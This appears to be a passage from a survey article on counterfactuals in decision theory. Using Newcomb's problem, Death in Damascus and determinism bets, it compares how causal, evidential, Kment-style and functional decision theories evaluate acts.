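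Even chances may be indeterminate, though. James Joyce gives the example of someone who asks about the child they would have had if they had had one more. What is the chance that she would have grown up to be a dentist? Joyce thinks there is no answer, because nothing about the actual world makes one number more reasonable than another. Joyce and Howard Sobel therefore use a formula that does not assume determinate counterfactual chances. It relies on imaging, which moves each world's probability to the nearest world or worlds where the supposition is true:

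Pᴬ(X) = Σ P(w) × wᴬ(X), summed over all worlds w.

Here wᴬ(X) is the share of w's probability that ends up on worlds where X is true, and all of w's probability has to end up on worlds where A is true. The expected utility is then

EU₃(A) = Σ Pᴬ(w) × V(w), summed over all worlds w.

When chances are partly indeterminate, Joyce only sets limits on the imaged probability Pᴬ(X). It must be at least the chooser's expectation of the chance X would have, and at most one minus the expectation of the chance ¬X would have. Suppose a chooser has credence 0.6 that X would have a chance of one half, and credence 0.4 that it would have no determinate chance. The lower limit is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The expected chance of ¬X is also 0.3, so the upper limit is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The formula gives an exact expected utility only after the chooser picks a number in that range.

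### Imaging on the Newcomb table

To image on one-boxing, the chooser has to decide which one-boxing world receives the probability of each two-boxing world. Suppose first that the nearest one-boxing world differs only in the act and its effects, so the opaque box has the same contents. Then the 0.005 probability of two-boxing with a full opaque box moves to one-boxing with a full opaque box, and the 0.495 probability of two-boxing with an empty opaque box moves to one-boxing with an empty opaque box. The one-boxing worlds also keep their original probabilities.

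| World | Original credence | After imaging on one-boxing | After conditioning on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Two boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Imaging on one-boxing gives a probability of 0.5 that the box is full, while conditioning on it gives 0.99. They differ because conditioning discards the two-boxing worlds and scales up the rest in proportion, whereas imaging moves the probability of each two-boxing world to the closest one-boxing world. Imaging on two-boxing also gives 0.5, so two-boxing is better by $1,000.

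Now suppose that the predictor is right in the nearest one-boxing world if and only if it is right in the actual world. The world with two boxes taken and an empty opaque box contains a correct forecast, so its probability of 0.495 moves to the world with one box taken and a full opaque box. The world with two boxes taken and a full opaque box contains a wrong forecast, so its 0.005 moves to the world with one box taken and an empty opaque box. The probability of a full box is now 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.99, the same as with conditioning, and the expected payoff of one-boxing is $979,000 higher than that of two-boxing.

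Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, defends this second kind of nearness. He argues that a chooser could hardly be 99% confident in the predictor while believing that it errs in a large share of the nearby worlds where the same choice comes up, since for all the chooser knows, the actual world is one of them. Dorst concludes that the predictor must be reliable across the nearby worlds, and that Gibbard and Harper's own formula then favours one-boxing.

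His argument is not decisive. Two-boxers can accept that the predictor is reliable in most nearby worlds where the choice comes up naturally, but still hold that supposing a different act means picking out one particular world, which may well be one where the prediction is wrong. Imaging doesn't settle this disagreement, because it takes the nearness relation as an input. Which worlds should count as near depends on whether a different choice may imply a different past, an inference decision theorists call backtracking.

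### When the formulas agree

Gallow proves that the three formulas give the same values under fairly ordinary conditions. Gibbard and Harper's sum agrees with Lewis's if counterfactual determinacy holds and each outcome both settles everything the chooser cares about and amounts to an act together with a state of the world. Lewis's sum agrees with the imaged one if the share wᴬ(X) is always the chance X would have if the chooser did A, and the chooser has no foreknowledge of how chance events will turn out. All three agree when all these conditions hold, provided they use the same interpretation of the boxed arrow. That requirement is why the calculations on the Newcomb table came out in matching pairs.

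Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, explains why foreknowledge matters. Suppose an act would start a process with a 50% chance of producing a good result, and the chooser knows this but has a premonition that the result will occur. Say the result is worth $100, the act costs $60, and the chooser has credence 0.8 in the result given the act. Lewis's formula uses the credence given the act and the hypothesis, so the act is worth 0.8 × 100 − 60 = $20. Sobel's formula uses the chance, so the act is worth 0.5 × 100 − 60 = −$10.

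Lewis thought such cases were much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. Rabinowicz suggests using "centered" chances, which take into account what happens after the choice. At a world where the chooser acts and the result follows, the result's centered chance given the act is 1. If the chooser in the example has credence 0.5 in performing the act, the probability of the result becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the act is worth $5. This probability reflects both the premonition and the chance, but the value of the act now depends on how likely the chooser thinks they are to perform it. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that foreknowledge raises no new problem for causal decision theory, and that some of the difficulties are problems for theories of what we suppose when we suppose an act.

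### Why conditional probability is not the probability of a conditional

Evidential decision theory uses P(O | A). Lewis proved in 1976 that no conditional has a credence that always equals P(O | A), if the conditional expresses an ordinary proposition that stays the same when the chooser learns something. If there were such a conditional, all decision theorists could use one formula and argue only about which conditional to put in it.

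The Newcomb table shows why. Suppose the probability of some conditional "one-box → full" always equals the conditional probability of a full box given one-boxing, even after the chooser learns something new.

1. The chooser's present credence in the conditional is P(full | one-box) = 0.99.
2. If the chooser learned that the box is full, the probability of "full" given one-boxing would be 1. Credence in the conditional would therefore be 1 as well.
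3. If the chooser learned that the box is empty, that probability would be 0, and so would credence in the conditional.
4. A present credence is the average of the credences the chooser would have after each possible discovery, weighted by how likely each discovery is. The box is full with probability 0.5, so the present credence in the conditional is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The same credence cannot be both 0.99 and 0.5. In general, these steps show that P(B | A) would have to equal P(B) whenever A is compatible with both B and ¬B. One proposition could then be evidence for another only by making it certain, which is why philosophers call this a triviality result.

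Despite the proof, a counterfactual's probability can equal P(O | A) on a particular occasion. Imaging with the predictor's accuracy held fixed gave 0.99 for a full box, just as conditioning did. But the two values differ once the chooser learns that the box is full. The chooser then has credence 0.99 in the one-boxing worlds and 0.01 in the two-boxing worlds. In the two-boxing worlds the forecast was wrong, and with that error held fixed, the box would have been empty if the chooser had taken one box. The credence in "if I took one box, the box would be full" therefore stays at 0.99, while the conditional probability rises to 1.

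Stalnaker's Thesis about indicative conditionals is the view most obviously undermined. Its supporters can follow Adams and deny that conditionals are true or false, or they can hold that the proposition a conditional expresses depends on the speaker's evidence. Fusco evaluates conditionals at sequences of worlds instead of single worlds, and derives both causal and evidential expected utility as special cases of one formula.

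Even if P(A □→ B) does not equal P(B | A) in general, a chooser who updates on their own decision to do A will assign the counterfactual probability P(B | A). By centering, A □→ B has the same truth value as B wherever A is true, so P(A □→ B | A) = P(B | A), as Gibbard and Harper noticed. With the contents of the box held fixed, the chooser's credence in "if I took one box, it would be full" is 0.5, but conditional on their taking one box, it is 0.99.

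This matters in a case that Andy Egan published in 2007. Mary would like to shoot a dictator, but only if she would hit him. A certain kind of brain lesion makes people murderous and gives them bad aim. Mary doubts that she will shoot, so she doubts that she has the lesion and expects that she would hit him if she shot. But if she found herself shooting, she would expect to miss. Egan argued that she should rely on the credence she would have then, P(shoot □→ hit | shoot), and not shoot.

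Egan also wanted to keep two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Fusco shows that this combination is impossible with Gibbard and Harper's counterfactuals, because using P(A □→ O | A) throughout is just evidential decision theory. The result also holds for Lewis's version with chances. It is a difficulty for causal decision theorists too, who still have to explain why choosers should ignore what they can foresee learning. Fusco favours the reply that accepting a counterfactual about chances changes someone's credences directly, rather than by ordinary conditioning on a new fact.

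### A walk in the rain

People often write Gibbard and Harper's formula with states of the world in place of outcomes, as Σ P(A □→ S) × V(A and S). *An argument against some causal decision theories*, a post on Schwarz's website, argues that the formula's recommendation can then depend on the words used to describe the states, a problem separate from those involving chance and prediction.

It is raining heavily. Someone would like a walk, but not in the rain, and has credence 0.2 that they will go. Their utilities are 5 for a dry walk, 1 for staying in while it rains, 0 for staying in while it is dry, and −5 for a wet walk. The natural states are "rain" and "no rain". We now replace "no rain" with a longer description: either it is not raining, or the person goes for a walk if and only if they do not actually go for a walk.

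The added clause is never actually true, because nobody walks if and only if they don't. So in the actual world, the long description is true exactly when "no rain" is. But inside a counterfactual, "actually" still refers to the actual world. If the person in fact stays in, then in the world where they walk, it is true that they do not actually walk, so the added clause is true there. The person's credence that the long description would be true if they walked is therefore at least 0.8. Since a walk in that state supposedly has utility 5, the expected utility of walking is at least 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3. Staying in has an expected utility of at most 1, so the formula ranks walking in the rain higher.

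Doing this calculation should make the person more confident that they will walk, which lowers the expected utility of walking. The two options have equal expected utility when the probability of walking is slightly below one half (4/9 with these utilities). But the person should not be indifferent between getting soaked and staying in.

One reply treats states as sets of worlds rather than sentences. If the person stays in, the long description picks out a set that includes rainy worlds where they walk, so "walk, and the long description is true" should not get a utility of 5. The calculation wrongly interpreted the description one way for the probability and another way for the utility. Using complete outcomes also works, as long as their descriptions don't reintroduce "actually". "If I walked, I would walk in the rain" has probability 1, and walking scores −5.

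Imaging avoids the problem more systematically. Gallow proves that the imaged expected utility is the same for every division of the worlds into states, as long as the value of each state is an average taken with imaged probabilities. The rainy walks keep their utility of −5 wherever the division puts them. Evidential decision theory has a similar advantage. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) explain in *Counterfactual Desirability* that Richard Jeffrey's formula gives an option the same value however it is divided into cases, while standard expected-utility theory can give different advice depending on how the problem is set up. Schwarz's example is therefore a strong reason to be careful with Gibbard and Harper's formula, but it does not count against using counterfactuals in decision theory generally.

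### Probabilities from chances and experts

The probability of a counterfactual can also be defined directly, without deriving it from truth conditions. Skyrms proposed that the probability of "if I did A, C would happen" is the chooser's expectation of the chance of C, given A and the factors outside the chooser's influence. For the coin this is 0.5, even if there is no fact about how the coin would land. Gibbard and Harper's formula then gives the $100 bet the correct value, −$99.50. In Newcomb's problem, if the contents of the box are outside the chooser's influence, in half the cases the chance of a full box is 1 and in the other half it is 0, so the probability is 0.5 for either option.

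Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals*, proposes a related account that uses an expert in place of chance. The expert reasons faultlessly and always knows as much about the world as anyone could at that time. The probability of a counterfactual is the credence we expect this expert to have in its "then" part, given that its "if" part is true.

Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, doubts that the numbers assigned to counterfactuals are really probabilities if counterfactuals have no truth values. He is criticizing Dorothy Edgington, who holds that counterfactuals are neither true nor false and ties their probabilities to conditional chances. Probabilities must be additive, so if two sentences are incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. But two sentences are incompatible if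 they cannot both be true, and it is hard to know what that means for sentences that are never true.

Hájek also asks how such numbers could guide bets. Suppose we know that nobody tossed a certain die at noon. On Edgington's view, "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed higher than 1" has probability 5/6 but is neither true nor false, so a bet on it has no winning condition. A conditional bet, which is called off if there was no toss, is worth nothing because we know there was no toss.

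These objections are less serious for a chooser than for someone looking back. During deliberation every option is still open, so a bet conditional on taking any one of them may well go ahead. The expected-utility formula also adds up probabilities under only one supposition at a time. Hájek accepts that two results can be incompatible under a single supposition, in the sense that they could not both happen given that supposition. His difficulty is with combining different suppositions, which the judge in the bail example needs to do. An expected chance for each option separately does not provide that combination.

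It is also unclear which chance to use. In an example of Edgington's, her car breaks down, so she misses a flight, and the plane crashes. Just before she missed it, she had a high chance of arriving safely if she boarded, yet it seems right to say that she would have died. Edgington therefore also takes into account later facts that bear on the outcome, if they are causally independent of whether she boarded. Hájek points out that the plane may have crashed because it was overloaded with passengers. In that case the crash was not independent of her boarding, since she would have added to the weight, but we still want to count the crash.

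### Whether counterfactual and causal decision theory differ

Most of these formulas come from people who called themselves causal decision theorists. Hedden argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) that this label is a mistake. He defends evaluating an act by the outcomes that would be likely if the chooser performed it, which he considers different from, and better than, causal decision theory. Gallow replies that Hedden's view is the most popular kind of causal decision theory.

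In one of Hedden's cases, which involves overdetermination, you want a window broken, and somebody has already thrown a rock that will break it. Throwing your own rock takes some effort, and it would knock the other one aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the window to break, but the window would break anyway, so you should not throw. Hedden accepts that existing causal theories imply this, but argues that the verdict departs from their guiding idea that a good act is one likely to cause good results.

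Gallow responds by distinguishing two causal relations. Token causation holds between particular events, such as your throw and the breaking of the window, and matters for who has to pay for the repair. You have causal influence over what happens when your choice makes a difference to it. In this case, you have no influence over whether the window breaks. Gallow argues from the original texts that causal decision theorists mostly had influence in mind, even if some occasionally wrote about causing results.

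Another case is someone who enjoys walking for its own sake. Going for a walk does not cause them to go for a walk, so Hedden suspects that a causal theory would overlook the pleasure. Gallow works through an example to show otherwise. The person can walk or sit at home. Either way, they have credence 0.5 in getting cake at dinner and 0.5 in getting jello. Walking then cake has value 4, walking then jello 2, sitting then cake 2, and sitting then jello 0. Lewis's formula gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 for walking and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 for sitting. Walking scores higher because V(A and K) includes the act's own value, even though K only concerns dinner.

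In Hedden's last case, you choose between two bets on Q, the proposition that the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together guarantee that you take bet A. Bet A wins $1 if Q is true and loses $10 otherwise. Bet B wins $10 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic. B pays more than A whether Q is true or false, and you do not control the laws or the distant past, so Hedden thinks a causal theory must recommend B. But if you take B, Q must be false and you lose $1, whereas taking A almost certainly wins you $1.

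Gallow replies that the comparison fails because you cannot take B while Q is true, so there is no such possibility to assign a value to. Lewis required every dependency hypothesis to be compatible with every available act, and Q is not. The theory's recommendation then depends on whether the past would have been different had you chosen differently. If it would have been slightly different, A is better. If it would have been the same, taking A is worth 11 × P(A) − 10 and taking B is worth −1, so A is better only if you are already more than 9/11 confident that you will take it. But Hedden's formula has the same consequences, given the same reading of the counterfactuals.

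Gallow's case is strong because in each example the difference disappears once both sides use the same conditionals. The one substantive disagreement he finds is about indeterminacy. Lewis thought that the chances of each outcome if an act were performed are usually determinate, even if it is indeterminate which outcome the act would have. Hedden doubts that anyone who rejects determinate outcomes should accept determinate chances, as does Joyce with his question about the unborn dentist.

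## Changing only the act and holding the past fixed

In causal decision theory, anything causally downstream of the act may change with it, and everything else is held fixed. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1981, reprinted from 1978) starts from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. Causal models can be used to calculate the answer.

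### Cutting the arrows into the act

A causal model has variables, an equation that gives each effect in terms of its direct causes, and starting values for the variables whose causes the model leaves out. Its graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, uses an intervention, which removes the equation for the act, cutting every arrow into it, and sets the act to the value under consideration. He then solves the remaining equations, so the change passes to the act's effects but never back to its causes.

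In Newcomb's problem with the simulating predictor, the chooser's code determines the act. Unless a fault occurs, the code also determines the forecast, and the forecast determines what is in the opaque box. The chooser does not yet know what the code returns. Intervening on the act cuts only the arrow from the code to the act, so each of the four possible backgrounds keeps the same credence and the same contents in the opaque box.

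| Code returns | Fault in forecast | Opaque box | Credence | Payoff if act set to one box | Payoff if act set to two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | No | Full | 0.495 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One box | Yes | Empty | 0.005 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Two boxes | No | Empty | 0.495 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Two boxes | Yes | Full | 0.005 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The probability of a full box is 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5 under either act, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Conditioning on one-boxing gave 0.99 because learning the act is evidence about what the code returned, but setting the act, with the arrow into it cut, provides no such evidence.

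The recommendation does not depend on the figure of 0.5. Since the act cannot change the contents, two-boxing is better by $1,000 for any credence p that the box is full. A chooser who is 99% sure the box is full expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $991,000 from two-boxing, and one who is 99% sure it is empty expects $10,000 and $11,000. Lu's *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation that defends causal decision theory, therefore treats p as a placeholder that the chooser can leave unspecified.

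The method holds fixed the past and also later events that the act does not influence. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* adapts an example of Dorothy Edgington's in which you decline to buy lottery ticket 17 just before a random draw, and 17 wins. It seems true that you would have won if you had bought the ticket, although the draw came after your decision. But it seems false that 17 would still have won if the company had used a different, equally fair machine. We hold the result fixed in the first case because your purchase has no influence on the draw, and let it vary in the second because the choice of machine does.

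### Letting the prediction change as well

English also allows a different reading of "if". In an example of Frank Jackson's that Gallow uses, you stand on a high roof with no safety net below. Someone says that if you jumped, you would die. You reply that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a net. Neither remark seems false. The first speaker holds the missing net fixed. Your reply is a backtracking counterfactual because you hold your caution fixed and infer a different past from a different act.

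In Newcomb's problem, the backtracking reading gives "if I took one box, the box would be full" a probability of 0.99, so it favours one-boxing. Terence Horgan argued in the early 1980s that this reading should guide the choice. He thought the chooser should compare worlds in which the forecast is correct, because the chooser is almost certain that the actual world will be one of them. One-boxers can also point out that 99 of every 100 people who act on the backtracking conditional find the million.

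The roof example shows why causalists distrust backtracking conditionals. Your remark about the net may be true, but if you jumped because of it, you would die. The remark is true only because you are cautious, and jumping because of it would be incautious. This objection does not fully apply to Newcomb's problem, where acting on the backtracking conditional usually works out well.

A stronger objection comes from cases like Stalnaker's smoker, who may have a genetic disposition that causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. If he may backtrack, he can reason that if he refrained, he would not have the disposition. He would then give up a pleasure to avoid a gene he already either has or lacks. Someone who backtracks to forecasts but not to genes needs to explain the difference. Dorst concludes that people attracted to Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept a theory much closer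 to evidential decision theory than they expected or stop defining causal decision theory by counterfactuals. Causalists usually do neither and instead stipulate that the relevant counterfactuals do not backtrack.

### When the past settles the act

Changing only the act while holding the past fixed is difficult if the laws of nature are deterministic, because the laws and the state of the world at any earlier time determine what the chooser does. For the chooser to have acted differently, either the earlier state would have had to be different or something would have had to break the laws.

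Lewis held that the nearest worlds with a different act match the actual world until shortly before the act, depart from it by a small "miracle" that breaks the actual laws, and obey those laws from then on. Others, including Cian Dorr, keep the laws and accept that the past would have differed all the way back. The differences could be microscopic, so this view does not by itself lead to one-boxing. A chooser can suppose that a few particles were in slightly different places long ago and that the opaque box still holds what it actually holds.

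Arif Ahmed devised bets that make both answers look bad. In Gallow's version, you choose between two bets while certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever breaks them.

| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

You should obviously take bet a, because you are certain that a will pay $10 if you take it and b will pay $1 if you take it. On Lewis's account, if you are going to take a, you will get $10, but if you had taken b, there would have been a miracle and you would have got $11. If you are going to take b, you will get $1, but if you had taken a, there would have been a miracle and you would have got nothing. Bet b is better in both cases, so causal decision theory recommends it. Dorr's account avoids this result, but causal decision theory recommends b on his account too if the columns are "the universe began in state c" and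 "it began in some other state", and you are certain that it began in c.

Kment describes another of Ahmed's cases, which doesn't involve money. You are confident that L, a deterministic principle, is a true law, and you can either assert L or deny it. You only want to say something true. Suppose L is true and you assert it. If you had denied it instead, with the past held fixed, some event would have violated L, and your denial would have been true. Whenever your assertion of L would be true, your denial would be too, so causal decision theory with Lewis's counterfactuals never ranks the assertion higher.

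Gallow answers that neither the laws nor the initial state depends on the choice. He models the bet on a miracle with three variables: which bet you take, whether there is a miracle, and how much you win. In this model, your choice doesn't affect whether there is a miracle, so when he sets the choice to b, the miracle variable stays at "no" and you win $1. A second model replaces the miracle variable with one for the initial state and gives the right answer for the other bet.

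Gallow's account gives up a principle of logic that standard accounts of counterfactuals accept. On this principle, if Q would be true and R would be true, then anything that follows from Q and R together would be true. Gallow accepts that if you had chosen b, there would have been no miracle, and also that if you had chosen b, the initial state would have been the same. No miracle and the same initial state together entail that you chose a, so the principle would imply that if you had chosen b, you would have chosen a. He blocks this inference by refusing to put all three variables in one model, because a correct model must allow every combination of values, and here one combination is impossible. His account therefore doesn't cover "if you had chosen b, either the past would have been different or there would have been a miracle". It would have to be extended to guide someone offered a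 bet on that disjunction, and he is unsure whether or how to extend it.

Kment changes the decision rule instead. He calls a fact "unaffected" if it is not causally downstream of the decision. The unaffected facts include the laws and, if there is no backwards causation, the whole past. He thinks it is wishful thinking to consider worlds where facts you know to be unaffected are different. Under determinism, though, the unaffected facts are compatible with only one of the acts. He therefore evaluates each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts permit it. Evaluated this way, bet a pays $10 and bet b pays $1.

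This rule also changes the verdict in Newcomb's problem. If the chooser is certain that earlier facts settle the choice, then assuming that they permit one-boxing means assuming that the chooser one-boxes. The probability of a full box is then 0.99, and one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If the chooser is certain that earlier facts leave both acts possible, the assumption adds no information, and the values are $500,000 and $501,000. A chooser who is unsure takes a weighted average of these values. If credence in determinism is 0.5, and the predictor and the two options are equally probable whether or not determinism is true, determinism gets a weight of one third, because half the deterministic cases rule out the act under evaluation. One-boxing is then worth about $663,000 and two-boxing about $338,000. On these assumptions, one-boxing has the higher value if credence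 in determinism exceeds about 0.2%.

Critics object that the advice of Kment's rule changes suddenly near certainty. Under the rule, a chooser who is sure that the past fixes a 99.99% chance of one act or the other should two-box, while a chooser who is sure that the past fixes the act completely should one-box. For a program, the difference could be a chip with a genuinely random one-in-ten-thousand chance of returning the wrong answer. Kment replies that the advice changes because there is an equally abrupt change in the credence that the box is full given that the past permits one-boxing. This explains the jump, but it will not persuade anyone who thought that such a small difference in the chip should not change the advice.

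Other causalists try to save more of the original theory. James Joyce argues that someone whose act is already settled does not face a real choice, so a chooser should evaluate the options on the assumption that the act is not settled. Kment replies with a choice between two bets. The bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. The bet on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 otherwise. Someone who followed Joyce's reasoning would take the second bet even if they were very confident of determinism.

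Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson propose ignoring any outcome that an act could lead to only by breaking a law of nature. Kment tests this with a coin tossed yesterday that had a 0.4 chance of landing heads. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state and the actual laws guarantee that you keep your arm down. Raising your arm wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Each act can win or lose without breaking a law, so the proposal excludes no outcomes. With the past held fixed, the probability of winning is 0.6 × Pr(P) + 0.4 if you raise your arm and 0.6 × Pr(P) if you keep it down. But if you raise your arm under determinism, P is false, and you can win only if the coin landed heads. Your actual chance of winning is therefore 0.4 if you raise your arm and 0.6 if you keep it down.

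### Probabilities that shift during deliberation

Newcomb's problem is unusual in that the recommendation is the same for every p. In *Death in Damascus*, a case from Gibbard and Harper, you can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in one of them. Death chose the city weeks ago, based on a very reliable prediction of where you would go. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, gives survival a value of 10 and dying 0, and starts you with credence 0.6 that Death chose Damascus. Your journey cannot change that choice, so going to Damascus is worth 4 and going to Aleppo is worth 6.

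You set off for Aleppo. As you become more confident that you are going there, you also become more confident that Death predicted it. Once you are 90% sure of going to Aleppo, it is worth about 1 and Damascus about 9. If you turn round and head for Damascus, the values shift the other way. Each city is worth roughly 10 × (1 − the probability that you go there), so causal decision theory recommends against whichever act you expect to perform. The intervention works the same way each time, but it takes your current credences as input, and the recommendation changes those credences.

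In Brian Skyrms's reply, the chooser deliberates in rounds. In each round, the chooser calculates the value of each act, becomes slightly more inclined towards acts that are better than the current average, and updates all other credences to match. Deliberation stops when another round would change nothing. In the Damascus case, this happens when the chooser gives each city a probability of 0.5, at which point going to either is worth 5. The theory then no longer favours switching to the other city, but it doesn't determine which city to choose.

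Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* shows that reaching equilibrium does not remove every difficulty. A merchant offers to choose your city by coin toss for a small fee. Death can predict whether you accept but not how the coin lands. Accepting gives you an even chance of survival, so with a fee of 0.1 it is worth 4.9. The causal values of the two cities always add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more, and causal decision theory never recommends the coin. Yet someone who goes straight to either city almost certainly dies. Lu argues that Death's ability to predict everything except the coin needs an explanation, and that supplying one weakens the intuition in favour of paying. But a predictor that runs the chooser's program has this ability without anything uncanny, because it can detect that the program asks for a coin toss without knowing the result.

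Fusco uses shifting credences to answer Adam Elga's dilemma about determinism. Let D be a deterministic theory you are very confident in, and let H be the proposition that the universe began in a state from which D leads to your raising your hand. You face two problems at different times. In the first, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. In the second, you get $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever you do, and an extra $1,000 for keeping your hand down. A causalist wants to bet on D in the first and take the extra $1,000 in the second. Let P₁ be your probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and P₂ your probabilities on the supposition that you do not.

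1. Betting on D requires P₁(D) to be greater than P₂(not D).
2. Taking the extra money, however small it is compared with the million, requires P₁(H) to be no greater than P₂(H).
3. If you raise your hand, D can be true only if H is, so P₁(D) is no greater than P₁(H). If you keep it down, H can be true only if D is false, so P₂(H) is no greater than P₂(not D).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together make P₁(D) no greater than P₂(not D), which contradicts step 1.

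Step 3 assumes that when you suppose an act, any combination that D rules out has probability zero. Lewis's miracles violate this assumption. Fusco accepts it but denies that the probabilities are the same in both problems. She treats the laws as a very accurate predictor of your acts. Learning what prizes are on offer changes what you expect to do, and therefore what you think the predictor forecast. The same person can thus start both problems with the same credences and finish with different ones.

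In her example, you choose between staying in Hoboken, New Jersey, and taking a free bus to Secaucus. One predictor leaves $10 in Hoboken if she predicts that you will stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicts that you will go. If you start with credence 0.75 that you will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75, and deliberation makes you more confident that you will stay. A second predictor pays $20 into your bank account if she predicts that you will stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever she predicts. That is a Newcomb problem, so you go. Elga's proof shows that no single set of final credences supports both choices, but an objection to causal decision theory would need to show that no single set of starting credences supports both.

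The reply does not cover someone who faces both problems at once. Fusco says the two problems then form a new one, with combined prizes, in which neither act is better under both forecasts. In New Jersey, staying would be worth $22.50 and going $23.75. Her reply also makes the choice depend on where deliberation began. With only the first predictor, a chooser who starts out expecting to stay settles for $10, although the $15 was available to anyone who expected to go. Fusco would prefer a form of the theory that allows a chooser to pass through worse expectations to reach better ones.

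### Why causalists leave the earlier run alone

A predictor that simulates the chooser strains the method, as the third row of the table for Newcomb's problem shows. To evaluate one-boxing there, the causalist changes only today's act and holds fixed yesterday's simulation, which returned "two boxes." This combination is possible, because the two runs are separate physical events and either computer could malfunction. But it means that the chooser evaluates one-boxing by supposing, in effect, that something goes wrong between the code and the act. A theory that intervenes on the decision procedure would change both runs.

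Causalists accept this consequence. Yesterday's run is over and today's act cannot affect it, so the chooser cannot make it have gone differently. The forecast is so accurate because the predictor used a copy of the code instead of a conversation or a questionnaire, but the act still has no influence over the forecast. The code is a common cause of both, like the gene that may cause both smoking and cancer. Lu writes that Gibbard and Harper would take both boxes even if the predictor never made a mistake.

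They also argue from dominance. In each row of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so the chooser is better off with both boxes whatever the code returned and whether or not there was a fault. Kment traces a related argument to Nozick. A chooser who knew what was in the box would take both, whether it held the million or nothing. It seems unreasonable to do something you know you would reject if you were better informed.

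One-boxers ask why, if two-boxers are so rational, they are not rich. Lu sets out two replies. Joyce says the comparison is unfair because the two groups faced different options. Nearly everyone who one-boxes could have had either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and nearly everyone who two-boxes could have had either nothing or $1,000. The two-boxers took the best option they had, and the one-boxers did not. Gibbard and Harper say a predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich, so the one-boxers' wealth reflects how the predictor awards prizes and doesn't show that one-boxing is rational. A causalist can also agree that rewriting the program before the predictor copied it would have been worthwhile, because changing the code then would still have caused the forecast to change.

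Kment's theory shows a limit to the argument from better information when the chooser is a deterministic program. Someone who knew what is in the box could still treat both acts as open, but someone who knew every fact that the decision cannot affect would also know the program's code, its input and the state of the machine, and therefore which act it is about to perform. Kment doubts that someone with that much information could assign any value to the other act. The dominance argument depends on comparing both acts in every row of the decision table, so he rejects it when the chooser is certain that the past settles the act. On his rule, a program that is certain of this should take one box.

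## Changing the output of the decision procedure

Anyone who lets the forecast vary with the choice but holds fixed the gene that causes cancer needs a reason for treating them differently. Functional decision theory provides one. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes a chooser who asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best result. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented the theory in a philosophy journal, with new counterexamples to its rivals. The graphical form of updateless decision theory in Soares and Fallenstein applies the same idea to whole policies.

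The theory uses subjunctive dependence, the relation between two processes that compute the same function. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and have no common history. A coincidental similarity isn't subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, if someone writes down what the Paris calculator shows, a different result would have led to a different note.

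### Intervening on the procedure

The method reuses the causalist's intervention but applies it at a different place in the model.

1. Add a node for what the decision procedure returns on the chooser's input. This is a "logical" node, because it stands for a fact about a function and not for an event at a particular time and place.
2. Draw an arrow from this node to every process that computes the function.
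3. For each option, set the node to that option and let everything downstream change.
4. Calculate the expected utilities and return the best option.

In the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor simulates the agent, arrows run from the node for the decision procedure's output to both today's act and yesterday's simulation. Causal decision theory changes only the act and holds the simulation fixed. Changing the procedure's output changes both, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether a fault made the prediction wrong.

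| Fault in forecast | Credence | Procedure set to one box | Procedure set to two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.99 | Full, $1,000,000 | Empty, $1,000 |
| Yes | 0.01 | Empty, $0 | Full, $1,001,000 |

The probability of a full box is 0.99 if the procedure returns "one box" and 0.01 if it returns "two boxes". The expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for one-boxing and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for two-boxing.

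Conditioning on the act gave the same values, but here they don't depend on the chooser's starting credence of 0.5 in each option. Suppose she is already almost certain that she will take one box, and therefore about 99% sure that it is full. This gives her no reason to take the extra $1,000, because to evaluate two-boxing she has to set the node to "two boxes", which also changes yesterday's simulation, so under that supposition the box is probably empty. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this doesn't involve believing that signals travel back in time.

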